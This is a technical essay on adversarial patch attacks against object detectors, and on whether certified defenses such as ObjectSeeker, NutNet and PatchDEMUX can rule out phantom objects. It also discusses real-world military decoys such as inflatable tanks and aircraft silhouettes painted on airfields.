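The small blocks matter because a patch usually covers little of the image but can fill a block. Lin and colleagues based the block size on earlier physical attacks, in which an effective patch was typically at least a thirtieth of the image's height. Smaller blocks make small patches easier to detect but also make NutNet mask more of the clean image.

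An autoencoder trained only on clean images tends to copy whatever it receives, including patches. To prevent this, the researchers pasted shapes filled with random noise into the training images and trained the network to turn those images into noise. NutNet is trained without adversarial patches, so it doesn't depend on the particular attacks its designers had collected.

Lin and colleagues tested NutNet with six detectors. For phantom-object attacks, they measured average precision as if the phantoms were real objects, so a lower figure is better for the defender. NutNet reduced it from 80.1% to 2.0%, and its defense performance against these attacks was more than 4.7 times that of the earlier methods compared. For hiding attacks, where higher is better, NutNet raised average precision from 49.3% to 72.6%. It reduced detector performance on clean images by 0.4% and increased processing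 time by 8%.

These results against phantoms are much better than either certificate can guarantee, and they come from a network with about 5,000 parameters. DisPatch, the diffusion-based defense, was also tested against both hiding and phantom-object attacks. It lowered the success rate of attacks that create arbitrary phantoms to 24.8%. The two phantom results use different measures and attacks, so they don't show which defense is better.

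The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues also covers both hiding and phantom-object attacks, but its main comparisons measure only how well 11 defenses restore detection of hidden people. The phantom tests are in an appendix. The main results can still help readers judge defenses that remove patches, because such a defense has to find a patch of either kind before removing it.

Zheng and colleagues built 94 types of patches from 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Averaged over the detectors, NutNet raised average precision for people from 30.7% to 76.5%, and PAD raised it to 76.1%. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, while NutNet took roughly 70 milliseconds. PAD also did worse with printed patches than its digital results suggested, because it tended to mistake people for patches and mask them. A system that used PAD to remove phantoms could therefore hide real pedestrians.

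Natural-looking patches were harder to remove. The table gives the average precision for detecting people under one ordinary attack (T-SEA) and two attacks that produce natural-looking patches.

| Attack | No defense | SAC | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 48.8% | 73.6% | 68.0% |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5% | 73.5% | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2% | 71.4% | 84.6% | 81.3% |

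SAC, which trains a separate network to outline patches, made almost no difference against the natural-looking patches. PAD and NutNet helped, but much less than they did against T-SEA. This is partly because the natural-looking patches hid fewer people to begin with, so there were fewer detections to recover.

This result is a reason for concern about phantom-object attacks. Many hiding patches look like bright noise, but Zheng and colleagues describe phantom patches as disguised to look like normal objects. Newer removal methods still depend on patches looking unnatural. *AntiStyler*, for instance, masks pixels in a "random" style that its designers associate with adversarial attacks. High scores against noisy hiding patches are therefore weak evidence that a defense would stop a phantom made to look like a stop sign.

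Training on more patches helps, though perhaps only with patches similar to those in the training set. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their patch collection, average precision under AdvCloak, an attack absent from that collection, rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Under Adversarial YOLO, it rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%. A defense that can miss one hiding attack after training on dozens of patches from other attacks may also miss phantoms, so its ability to recognise them needs to be tested.

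### Attackers who know about the defense

An adaptive attacker optimises the patch to deceive the detector and evade the defense at the same time. Lin and colleagues found that NutNet remained robust against such attackers. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals, since a patch that NutNet can rebuild well has to resemble a clean image and then loses much of its effect on the detector.

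Zheng and colleagues are less optimistic about these defenses. In their adaptive tests, attackers bypassed SAC easily, and NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which uses a randomised diffusion model. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes it difficult to optimise a patch against the defense. This obstacle affects current attack methods, but a better optimiser could remove it.

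NutNet relies on a conflict that is also likely to be weaker for phantoms. A hiding patch has to disrupt the detector while looking harmless, and doing one makes the other harder. A phantom only has to look like the object it imitates. A plain photograph of a stop sign does that, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs would probably reconstruct it easily.

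## Could a certificate rule out phantom objects?

A certificate could rule out phantom objects that lie away from the patch, and large ones with some tradeoff. It can't usefully rule out a phantom small enough to fit inside the patch, because a detector guaranteed never to report such a phantom would also miss real objects of that size in the same place.

### What the proof has to show

Let A(x) be the set of all images that the attacker can make from a clean image x under the threat model. Take a class c, such as "person", and a part R of the scene where the clean image has no object of that class. The guarantee against phantoms is:

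for every x′ in A(x), the output contains no box of class c centred in R.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee requires only that the defense return at least one good box for every attacked image, so its proof can follow a single box through the defense and ignore the rest of the output. A proof against phantom objects has to account for every box the defense might return.

The guarantee is worth little by itself, since a detector that never reports anything satisfies it. A useful defense must also find the real objects in clean images and, ideally, keep finding them under attack.

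### Counting votes

One way to get both guarantees is to take a vote across several views of the image. Suppose a defense makes n views, each with different parts blanked out, and runs the detector on all of them. The defense reports a pedestrian at a given place in the scene if the detector finds one there in at least q views. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at most m views show any of it.

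The attacker controls the votes of those m views and no others. This gives two conditions, which have to hold for every allowed patch position:

- The defense provably reports a real pedestrian if the views without the patch give at least q yes votes.
- It provably reports nothing on an empty stretch of road if the false yes votes from the views without the patch, plus m, come to less than q.

With nine views, of which the patch can reach three, the choice of q has these effects:

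| Votes needed (q) | Yes votes needed from the six clean views to prove presence | False votes allowed in the clean views when proving absence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Proof impossible |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | Proof impossible | 3 |

With q = 1, the defense reports an object if any view detects it, which is roughly how ObjectSeeker combines its boxes. One clean view is enough to keep a real pedestrian in the output, but an attacked view can also create a phantom on its own. With q = 4, at least four views must detect an object, so the three attacked views can't create a phantom by themselves, but four of the six clean views have to recognise a real pedestrian.

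The defense can certify against both hiding and phantom attacks only if the vote threshold q is greater than m, the largest number of views a patch can appear in, and no greater than n − m, where n is the total number of views. It therefore needs at least 2m + 1 views. ObjectSeeker's masks don't meet this condition. A 55-pixel-wide patch in the street photograph appears in up to 67 of the 120 masked views, which can leave only 53 clean. Ruling out phantoms would take a threshold of 68 votes, but a pedestrian is guaranteed at most 53. To meet the condition, each view would have to show much less of the image, which makes detectors less accurate.

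### Why small objects set a limit

Any voting rule that excludes phantoms also drops some real objects. If a pedestrian is small enough to fit inside an allowed patch region, at most three of the nine views show any part of them. With q = 4, the defense misses the pedestrian, even with a perfect detector and no attacker.

Better masks or a better detector wouldn't help. The following argument is a deduction from the threat model and doesn't come from any of the papers. Let x₀ be a photograph of an empty stretch of road, and x₁ the same photograph with a real pedestrian who fits inside an allowed patch region. In the notation of the threat model, r is 0 inside that region and 1 outside it. The two photographs are identical outside the region, so

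x₁ = r ⊙ x₀ + (1 − r) ⊙ x₁.

The photograph with the real pedestrian, x₁, belongs to A(x₀), the set of attacked versions of x₀, because an attacker could have produced exactly the same pixels by pasting a picture of the pedestrian onto the empty road. A certificate that no image in A(x₀) leads to a "person" box at that spot can therefore be true only if the detector misses the real pedestrian in x₁.

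The defense can't avoid the problem by reporting an attack on x₁, because every small pedestrian in an ordinary scene would then cause a false alert.

Many real objects are small enough for this to matter. In MS COCO, 47.2% of labelled objects have a smaller area than a patch covering 1% of the image, as do 9.7% of those in PASCAL VOC. These figures are slightly too high for a square patch, because an object such as a lamp post can have a small area and still be too tall to fit. They would be about right for a threat model that allowed rectangles of any shape.

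Getting both guarantees at once is harder still. The 40-by-100-pixel pedestrian in the street photograph is too tall for a 55-by-55 patch to cover, but a patch can cover either half. An attacker can therefore make the same image, showing only the pedestrian's upper half with plain road below, either by painting road over the legs in this photograph or by painting a head and torso into the photograph of the empty road. A certificate against hiding requires a "person" box in that image, while a certificate against phantoms forbids one.

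No detector can have certificates against both hiding and phantom objects for an object that two patches could together cover. The voting rule gives the same result. At most six of the nine views show a pedestrian that two patches could cover, and a patch on the legs can corrupt three of those, leaving three votes when four are needed. Alerts help here because the defense can raise one when only half a pedestrian is visible without violating either certificate.

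Real photographs differ from the idealised pair x₀ and x₁ because a pedestrian casts a shadow, may be reflected in a wet road, and can slightly change the camera's exposure. If any of these effects reach beyond the patch region, x₁ is no longer an exact attacked version of x₀, and a detector could in principle use the missing shadow to reject a fake. But such a detector would also miss real pedestrians on overcast days, when shadows are faint. If the threat model's region is large enough to include the shadow, the limit applies again.

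A better option is to use context. In places where no real object of the class ever appears, a certificate can rule out phantom objects without making the detector miss real ones, so the detector could safely refuse to report a small stop sign in the middle of the sky. This doesn't work for a poster at the roadside, where real stop signs stand.

### Phantoms away from the patch

The limit applies only if the attacker can paint the object. If a patch on a wall makes the detector report a pedestrian on the empty road ten metres away, the pixels at that spot still show an empty road, so a detector could in principle correctly report no pedestrian there.

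A simple check would prove that a patch can't get a phantom object confirmed in a box it doesn't touch. The defense blanks out everything outside a reported box and runs a classifier on what remains. If the box contains none of the patch, the classifier receives the same pixels as it would without an attack, so it confirms a phantom pedestrian only if it would also classify that piece of clean road as a pedestrian. The filter that Xiang and Mittal propose for phantom boxes already works this way, so the proof applies to it for boxes that miss the patch completely, even if the classifier isn't robust.

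An evaluator could certify a clean image by testing every box that the defense might return. If the defense rounds box edges to an 8-pixel grid, a 416-by-416-pixel image has about 1.9 million possible boxes. The classifier would have to label none of the boxes in the empty part of the scene "person". This is a demanding requirement, but a failure in one corner would void the certificate only for that corner. The check would also delete real objects that a model recognises only from their surroundings.

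Confining phantoms to the patch limits their number. Suppose the defense also keeps at most one box touching any patch-sized region. In the street scene, with four correct boxes and one false one, a patch on an empty wall could then lower precision from 80% to 67% but no further, as long as the correct boxes survive. In a crowd, however, this rule could discard correct boxes, because several real people can stand within one patch-sized region.

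Such a certificate would cover the less common threat, however, since phantoms in physical tests have mostly appeared on the patch itself.

### Certified precision for labels

Researchers have already certified a limit on false positives for a simpler task, multi-label classification. A multi-label classifier lists the classes present in an image, such as "person, car, bicycle", without locating or counting the objects. PatchDEMUX, which researchers at Berkeley and Princeton presented in 2025, splits this task into one yes-or-no question per class and protects each answer with an existing certified classifier defense. The experiments used PatchCleanser.

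For each class, the certification procedure checks whether any allowed patch could change the answer. A present class that passes is a guaranteed true positive. A present class that fails counts as a possible false negative, and an absent class that fails counts as a possible false positive. *PatchDEMUX* then defines

certified precision = TP(lower bound) / (TP(lower bound) + FP(upper bound)),

and certified recall in the same way, with false negatives in place of false positives.

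The street photograph contains three of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes: person, car and bicycle. Suppose the procedure succeeds for "person" and "car" but fails for "bicycle", and also fails for two of the 17 absent classes, "bus" and "motorbike". There are then at least two true positives, at most one false negative and at most two false positives. Certified recall is 2/3 and certified precision is 2/4.

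This count is too pessimistic if there is only one patch. For example, a patch might be able to add the label "bus" only from the lower left of the image, and "motorbike" only from the right. One patch can't be in both places, so an attacker can add only one of the two labels, and certified precision rises to 2/3. The location-aware step corrects for this by recording, for each class that failed, the patch positions from which an attack might work. It then finds the position from which the most classes might be attacked and counts only those classes.

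The main test used about 41,000 MS COCO images and a patch covering about 2% of the image. An undefended classifier had an average precision of 91.1% on clean images, and PatchDEMUX had 85.3%. Certified average precision was 44.9%. The results for different attackers were:

| Attacker | Certified precision at 50% certified recall | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tries only to add false labels | 62.1% | 49.5% |
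| Tries only to remove true labels | 58.2% | 46.0% |
| Worst case for both | 56.0% | 44.9% |
| Any attacker, without the location-aware step | 51.0% | 41.8% |

The worst case combines the best patch position for adding labels with the best position for removing them. These positions can differ, so a single patch may not be able to achieve the worst case. On PASCAL VOC, which has fewer classes, the certified figure was 56.0% and the clean figure was 92.6%.

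Attacks that add labels look weaker in this table partly because of the metric. As *PatchDEMUX* explains, removing a true label lowers both precision and recall, while adding a false one lowers only precision. The table therefore doesn't show that phantom labels are less harmful in practice.

Certified precision also drops steeply as certified recall rises, from 95.7% at 25% recall to 26.4% at 75% recall. The number of absent classes is probably one reason. An image with three of the 80 COCO classes has 77 absent ones, so even if certification fails for only 2% of them, the bound has to allow for about 1.5 false labels.

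### From labels to boxes

A bound on an image's labels does little to limit phantom boxes. The street photograph already contains a car, so the label "car" stays correct even if a patch adds a hundred phantom cars. PatchDEMUX can certify that a class is absent only when the image contains no object of that class.

Labels could still be used to veto boxes. An ordinary detector could run alongside PatchDEMUX, with the system deleting every "bus" box when PatchDEMUX outputs no "bus" label. If the absence of that label is certified, no patch can make the system report a bus anywhere in the image. This would guarantee protection against phantom boxes using existing parts, although it seems that nobody has tested it. It would be most useful for scenes that are normally empty, because on a busy street the classes that an attacker would most like to imitate are usually present already.

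Dividing the image into tiles and certifying each one separately would make the veto more local, but the patch would cover a larger share of a tile than of the whole image. With 16 tiles, a patch covering 2% of the image covers up to 32% of a tile. At 32%, PatchDEMUX's certified average precision falls almost to zero.

PatchCleanser works with any classifier that gives a yes-or-no output, so it could also test each of the detector's candidate boxes, of which YOLOv3 has 10,647. For each box and class, it could check whether a patch can raise the score above the threshold. If no patch can do this for any "car" box near an empty stretch of road, no phantom car can appear there.

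This too is only a deduction, but it is probably the most direct way to get a phantom certificate for boxes. One obstacle is computing time. PatchDEMUX took 5.7 seconds per image with its default 36 masks, compared with 0.03 seconds for the undefended classifier. The other obstacle is that double masking tends to delete small objects.

### How double masking deletes a small pedestrian

PatchCleanser uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. It then answers the question in two rounds, as *PatchDEMUX* describes:

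1. It applies each mask in turn and runs the classifier. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise it takes each mask that gave a minority answer, adds every mask in the set to it as a second mask, and runs the classifier again. If all these answers agree, it returns the minority answer. If no minority mask passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

The certificate requires the classifier to give the right answer on the clean image under every pair of masks. This is enough because one mask, the good mask, covers the patch, so the answer under it is right whichever second mask PatchCleanser adds. If the right answer is in the minority, the good mask passes the second round and PatchCleanser returns that answer. If a wrong answer is in the minority, its mask fails the second round because adding the good mask restores the right answer.

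Suppose we use the procedure to check whether a clean photograph of a road contains a person. The photograph shows one small, real pedestrian. One of the 36 masks covers the pedestrian completely, and the other 35 leave the pedestrian recognisable.

In the first round, 35 views give "yes" and one gives "no", so PatchCleanser tests the mask that gave "no". That mask hides the pedestrian, so all 36 second-round views also give "no". Because they agree, PatchCleanser returns "no" and misses the pedestrian, even though nobody attacked the photograph.

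A fake pedestrian on a patch would also produce 35 yes answers and one no, followed by 36 noes, but in that case the final "no" would be correct. Double masking gives the same answer in both cases because the pixels are identical.

The method also drops some objects that the theoretical limit would allow it to keep. On a 384-by-384-pixel image, a patch covering 2% of the area is about 54 pixels wide. For six masks in a row to cover every position of that patch, each must be about 109 pixels wide and take up about 8% of the image. A real object of nearly that size can disappear if it lines up with a mask. Using more masks would allow each to be smaller, but would take more time.

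Image-level labels partly conceal this effect. The street photograph has three pedestrians, so when a mask covers one of them, the other two are still visible and the classifier still labels the image "person". A detector that makes a separate prediction for each location can't rely on the other pedestrians in this way. The surroundings can help both the classifier and the detector, for example if a masked view still shows the pedestrian's shadow.

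### Certificates for pixels

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "road" or "car", so it is closer to detection than image-level labelling is. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues certify these pixel labels with Demasked Smoothing in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022). The method hides most of the image in each view, fills in the hidden parts with an inpainting model, runs an ordinary segmentation model on the result, and labels each pixel by a vote across the views.

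In the best-performing version, five views each show a different set of vertical strips as wide as the patch. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it can affect at most two views. If all five views agree that a pixel is "road", an attacker can change at most two votes, which leaves a three-to-two majority for "road". In general, the voting rule requires at least 2m + 1 views when a patch can affect m of them.

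A pixel's certificate rules out phantoms as well as hiding at that pixel. If every pixel in a stretch of road is certified as "road", no patch can change their labels to "car". With a patch covering 0.5% of the image, the method correctly certified 46% of the pixels in ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes.

The results also show the price for small objects. Mean recall, the share of pixels found in each class averaged over the classes, changed as follows on clean images:

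| Classes | Ordinary segmentation | With voting | Certified with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ones, such as road, building and sky | 70.9% | 60.8% | 41.3% |
| All | 64.5% | 29.8% | 13.0% |

Any object narrower than the patch appears in at most two of the five views, and the other three give an inpainting model no evidence that it should draw a car there. Under the voting rule, such objects should usually be outvoted, which is consistent with the large drop for all classes. Poor inpainting probably adds to the drop.

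Yatsura and colleagues report certified recall but not certified precision. They explain that an uncertified pixel might end up in any class, and that a non-trivial upper bound on false positives is "not straightforward". For example, suppose cars cover 2% of an image and all their pixels have certificates, but 54% of the image's pixels have none. In the worst case, all of those uncertified pixels would be classified as "car", so certified precision would be 2/56, or less than 4%.

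One patch can't reach all those pixels from a single position, so a location-aware step like PatchDEMUX's should improve the bound, though the two methods haven't been combined. Even then, a bound on pixels wouldn't translate directly into a bound on boxes. Two phantom cars next to each other form a single region of "car" pixels, and a few stray uncertified pixels may or may not be enough for a phantom object.

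Yatsura's team also tested a version that returns the ordinary segmentation unchanged and flags each pixel where any masked view disagrees with it. With a patch covering 1% of the image, this version certified 63.6% of the pixels correctly but also falsely flagged 20% of the correctly classified pixels. Unlike DetectorGuard's alerts, these flags leave the rest of the image usable. However, this version would tend to flag a small real car, because one of the masks hides the car completely.

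### What classifier defenses could add

Most other certified defenses assign one label to each image. A system could apply them to the crop inside each box if the patch covers only a small part of the crop.

Some defenses certify a warning instead of an answer. *CrossCert* does this by comparing the outputs of different certified recovery defenses. HiCert, the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, warns if any masked view gets a different label from the full image, or the same label with low confidence.

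Suppose a patch has changed the label of a piece of road from "background" to "person". One mask covers the patch, so that masked view looks the same as it would without an attack. If the classifier labels this view anything other than "person", HiCert warns because the labels differ. If the classifier wrongly labels it "person" too, HiCert can still warn, but only if the confidence is low. HiCert therefore certifies a clean image when every wrong label among its masked views has low confidence. Earlier masking methods required all of the labels to be right.

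HiCert could be useful for phantoms, since a classifier may well give odd labels to a partly masked piece of road. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. But it also warns about more clean images. A real pedestrian small enough to fit under one mask would always trigger a warning if the masked view looked like background.

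MRCert, by contrast, can certify an image that may already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues tested it on patched images and also measured how often both a clean image and all its patched versions would receive a valid certificate with the right label. On ImageNet, the share was 38.7% for a 16-pixel patch and 15.6% for a 32-pixel one.

With a certificate of this kind, an operator could know that the frame on the screen contains no person, whatever a patch in it shows. That would be much more useful against phantoms than a benchmark score, but small objects make it risky. MRCert searches for one mask after which the answer stays the same under any further masks, and it treats that mask as having removed a patch. In the photograph of the road with one small pedestrian, the mask over the pedestrian passes this test, since all the views after it show an empty road. If MRCert's rules were applied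 to the question "is there a person?", they would certify the answer "no" even though the pedestrian is there.

The certificate would correctly guarantee that no further patch can change the answer, but the answer would be wrong. This situation should be rare in the images Zhou's team used to test MRCert, which each had one main object, usually a large one, but it would be common in street scenes. Better masks, such as those in CertMask, might reduce the number of real objects affected, but they can't distinguish an object from a patch with the same pixels.

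### Two lists instead of one

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a certificate that limits phantom boxes under patch attacks. *Detection as Regression* (2020) certifies boxes, but against small changes spread over the whole image. It puts upper and lower bounds on the coordinates of a predicted box, and counts the box as certifiably correct if even the worst box within those bounds overlaps the true one enough. A patch breaks the assumption that pixel changes are small, because it can turn black pixels white.

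A detector could avoid part of the conflict between the two guarantees by returning two lists. With the nine views from the voting example, the long list would contain every object reported by at least one view, and the short list would contain only those reported by at least four. It can then be possible to prove that a real pedestrian is on the long list and that a phantom is not on the short one. The image of the upper half of a pedestrian no longer causes a contradiction, because it can be on the long list without being on the short one.

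A small, distant pedestrian would appear only on the long list, along with any phantom that a patch creates. The operator would have to decide what to do about objects on only one list. The short list might never help with nearly half the objects in a dataset like MS COCO.

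## Do decoys built to look like real targets fall outside both guarantees?

Most decoys built to look like real targets fall outside both guarantees. A patch certificate limits how much a detector's output can change when someone adds a patch to a scene, and an inflatable tank in a field is already part of the scene. A phantom guarantee can formally cover decoys that appear small enough in the image to fit inside the allowed patch region, but only if the detector also stops detecting real targets of the same size.

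### The decoy is in the clean image

Both kinds of certificate apply to every image in A(x), the set of attacked versions of a clean image x. If x is a drone photograph of a field with an inflatable decoy tank, the decoy appears in every image in A(x), except where a patch covers it. The certificate therefore compares the field with the decoy to the same field with the decoy and a patch, and doesn't compare either one to the empty field.

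DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker would not catch the inflatable either. In DetectorGuard, the base detector draws a box around the inflatable, and anything the objectness predictor marks is in the same place, so there is no alert. ObjectSeeker keeps every box detected in the unmasked image, including the one around the inflatable. NutNet, which removes parts of an image that don't resemble ordinary photographs, would probably leave the inflatable in place too, because the image is an ordinary photograph of a tank-shaped object.

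The maker of a decoy also needs no knowledge of the detector. Published hiding patches often fail on unfamiliar detectors, as Wang's team found with commercial cars. An inflatable tank has the shapes and colours that any camera-based detector must use to recognise tanks, so it should work against many of them. Training a detector to recognise tanks more reliably may even make it more likely to mistake a good copy for a real one.

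### What the labels decide

Whether detecting an inflatable tank counts as an error depends on how it is labelled in the test set. Suppose a photograph shows three real tanks and two inflatables. The detector draws a "tank" box around each of the five, and ObjectSeeker can certify two of the real tanks and both inflatables.

| Annotator's label for the inflatables | TP | FP | Precision | Certified recall for tanks |
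|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tank" | 5 | 0 | 100% | 4/5 |
| "Decoy" | 3 | 2 | 60% | 2/3 |

The detector's output is the same in both rows. In the first, the annotator labels the inflatables as tanks, either by mistake or because the test is only whether the detector recognises tank shapes. ObjectSeeker's guarantee then covers the decoy, so no allowed patch can stop the detector from reporting it, which is what the decoy's owner wants.

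In the second row, the detector makes two errors without any patch. This is ordinary misclassification, and a patch certificate can't remove it. A(x) includes the clean image x, because an attacker may "paint" the pixels that were already there. A guarantee that no image in A(x) produces a "tank" box on the inflatable therefore already fails on x. A certified precision score would at least reflect these errors, since the lower bound for this photograph could not exceed 60%.

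### Decoys that fit inside the patch region

The argument so far assumes that the clean image is the photograph with the decoy in it. Someone could object that the clean image should be the empty field, and that the inflatable decoy is just a large patch added to it. For distant objects, this objection is formally correct.

A battle tank is roughly 9.5 metres long with its gun pointing forward. It fits inside the 55-pixel-wide patch of the earlier examples if the 640-by-480 image covers more than about 110 metres of ground from left to right. A Tu-95 bomber, with a wingspan of 50 metres, fits if the image covers more than about 580 metres. Satellite images of airfields usually cover more than that.

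If the inflatable and its shadow fit inside the region, a phantom certificate for the empty field would rule out a "tank" box there. By the limit derived earlier, the detector would then also have to miss real tanks of that size in that field. A reconnaissance unit would be unlikely to accept this, because most of its targets are far away and so look small.

The certificate would also assume a single patch. Two inflatable decoys at opposite ends of the field would violate that assumption, and an army using decoys would probably deploy more than one.

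### Training the detector to recognise decoys

Another response is to collect photographs of decoys, label them as a separate class and retrain the detector. This can work where the differences are visible, such as thick seams or a sagging gun barrel on an inflatable. But in the image that shows 110 metres of ground, each pixel covers about 17 centimetres, so a five-centimetre seam would be hard to see.

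The speed of retraining also matters. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at an event recorded in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on its vehicles the day after the new model arrives. Her command was therefore about to test tools that would let soldiers label new images and retrain a model without an engineer's help.

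A decoy class would also let the enemy disguise real tanks as decoys. A crew could tape fake seams to the hull, and the detector might then classify the tank as a decoy. If ObjectSeeker certified the "decoy" label on an inflatable, the certificate would only guarantee that the "decoy" box stays in the output. A patch could still add a "tank" box in the same place, just as it can add a "bus" box to a parked car.

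### Aircraft painted on the ground

Since 2023, satellite images have shown aircraft silhouettes painted on Russian airfields. Like an adversarial patch, each silhouette is a flat, bounded area whose appearance someone has chosen, but like a decoy, it also looks like the target to people and didn't have to be optimised against a model. A phantom guarantee covers the silhouette if the clean image shows the bare tarmac and the allowed region is large enough, but not if the clean image dates from after the painting.

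The evidence that the silhouettes exist is strong. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* (2023) includes a Planet Labs satellite image of Engels air base, taken on 29 September 2023. It shows one finished Tu-95 silhouette and another that seems half done. The finished one has car tyres across its wings and fuselage, like the real bomber parked beside it. According to Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes*, the British Ministry of Defence reported painted fighters at Kirovskoe in Crimea and similar scenes at 12 or more other bases. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) names Mozdok, Belbek, Gvardeyskoye and Krymsk among those bases. Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs* shows a painted submarine next to a real one, in an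 image credited to the French space agency and Airbus.

Such credits are worth checking. Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes a viral post that used an AI-generated picture of decoy planes painted on the ground to attract strikes.

The purpose of the silhouettes is less certain. The War Zone thought they were mainly meant to fool satellites, and called the idea that they would confuse drone operators "a major reach". Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), considered the likely targets to be one-way attack drones whose simple cameras recognise aircraft shapes. The Aviationist believes the tactic has probably helped prevent some attacks, though it bases this on judgement rather than a count. At some bases, Russian helicopters have regularly landed on the silhouettes, so later satellite images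 can show that the aircraft are fake.

### Real targets in disguise

The reverse case is a real target made to look harmless, such as a tank under a frame that resembles a barn. The detector misses the tank in the clean image, so DetectorGuard's certification procedure rejects the tank at the first step. ObjectSeeker's procedure also fails to certify it, because no masked view is likely to produce a "tank" box. The tank lowers certified recall if the annotator knew it was there, and otherwise isn't counted.

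Sometimes the detector's label would be correct. Phil Haun, who flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo in 1999, watched Serbian troops drive from village to village in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking (Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes 28 missions). A detector would have been right to label such a vehicle "car".

The tyres on Russian bombers are a partial disguise. Satellite images and photographs show them on Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers and at least one Su-34. The usual explanation is that they confuse missiles with image-matching seekers, which compare camera images with stored pictures of the target. When the tyres first appeared, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* raised this as a possibility and said their effectiveness was unknown. A year later, the same outlet's *Russia Covering Aircraft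 With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported that the US military had confirmed this explanation.

That goes further than the remark it is based on. At the CSIS event, Moore gave the example of a plane seen from above with tyres on its wings, and said that "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She named no country in that passage and cited no test. Her remark is good evidence that trained detectors struggle with such images, since her command uses such detectors. It is weaker evidence about Russia's motive, and no evidence that tyres have ever caused a missile to miss a bomber.

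A hiding certificate would help little here, because the tyres are spread across the wings and fuselage, and a region containing them all would cover most of the aircraft. ObjectSeeker certifies few objects even against a much smaller patch on the object.

Some camouflage is aimed only at machines. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) describes a learned pattern, placed on or beside a plane, that hides it from a YOLO detector. A person would still see the plane, but may never be shown the image if software filters the images first. This is an ordinary hiding attack, and a certificate applies if the pattern fits the threat model. Zebra-like stripes on Russian trucks may work similarly. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reports that the stripes could hide the trucks from Ukrainian drones, but AI experts expect any vivid pattern to stop working soon.

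### Pilots and drone crews

The best-documented successes of decoys are in fooling people. In Kosovo, Haun and other A-10 pilots mostly stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid Serbian missiles and guns, and searched for targets by eye and with 20-power binoculars. Haun saw more and more decoys as the war went on. The Independent described fake tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels, and a polyethylene bridge, 300 metres from a real one, that NATO "destroyed" many times.

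NATO later investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent gave the results:

| Finding | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on site | 26 |
| Hit supported by several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

NATO counted 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes across all types of target, or 2.3%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). Its author, Rebecca Grant, had consulted for the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign.

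These figures are probably too low because they count only the decoys that somebody eventually recognised. NATO validated a strike if one other source, such as cockpit video, supported the crew's report. A decoy that fooled the pilot might also fool analysts watching the video, who would then record it as a tank.

It is hard to say how much too low that figure is. The Independent reported that the fake tanks took many more hits than the real ones. Even if all 60 unconfirmed strikes and all 19 duplicates had been on decoys, they would bring the total for decoys to only 88, against 93 strikes counted as real. The newspaper's claim can therefore be true only if some of those 93 were also on decoys, which is possible because investigators found wrecks for only 26 of them.

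The missing wrecks have other explanations. Grant writes that the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters to take damaged tanks home. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, says that the Serbs had few such vehicles and a team on the ground found no drag marks. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations showed only nine fewer tanks after the war than before. RAND concluded that the damage was relatively modest but remained uncertain. Some bombs may also have missed.

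In 2022, wooden copies of American rocket launchers fooled Russian drone crews in Ukraine. A senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that the decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks (reprinted in the Press Herald). The official was anonymous and had an interest in making them look effective, but the newspaper saw photographs of the decoys.

Russia now uses more decoys, though nobody outside the country knows how many. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, puts its imports of inflatable aircraft, tanks and launchers, mostly from China, at about €110 million. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports at least 10 billion roubles, which appears to be the same figure, but warns that the customs code also covers sports and camping goods, so the true total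 could be much smaller. According to Militarnyi, some inflatable aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars.

### Seekers and trained detectors

Other decoys are built to fool radar and heat sensors and would not fool a person who saw them. In March 2022, US intelligence officials found that Russian Iskander missiles were releasing small devices in flight. Gluck (2022), in *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine*, explains that the devices emit radio signals to confuse radars and heat to attract interceptor missiles. They do not target camera-based detectors, so no patch certificate applies.

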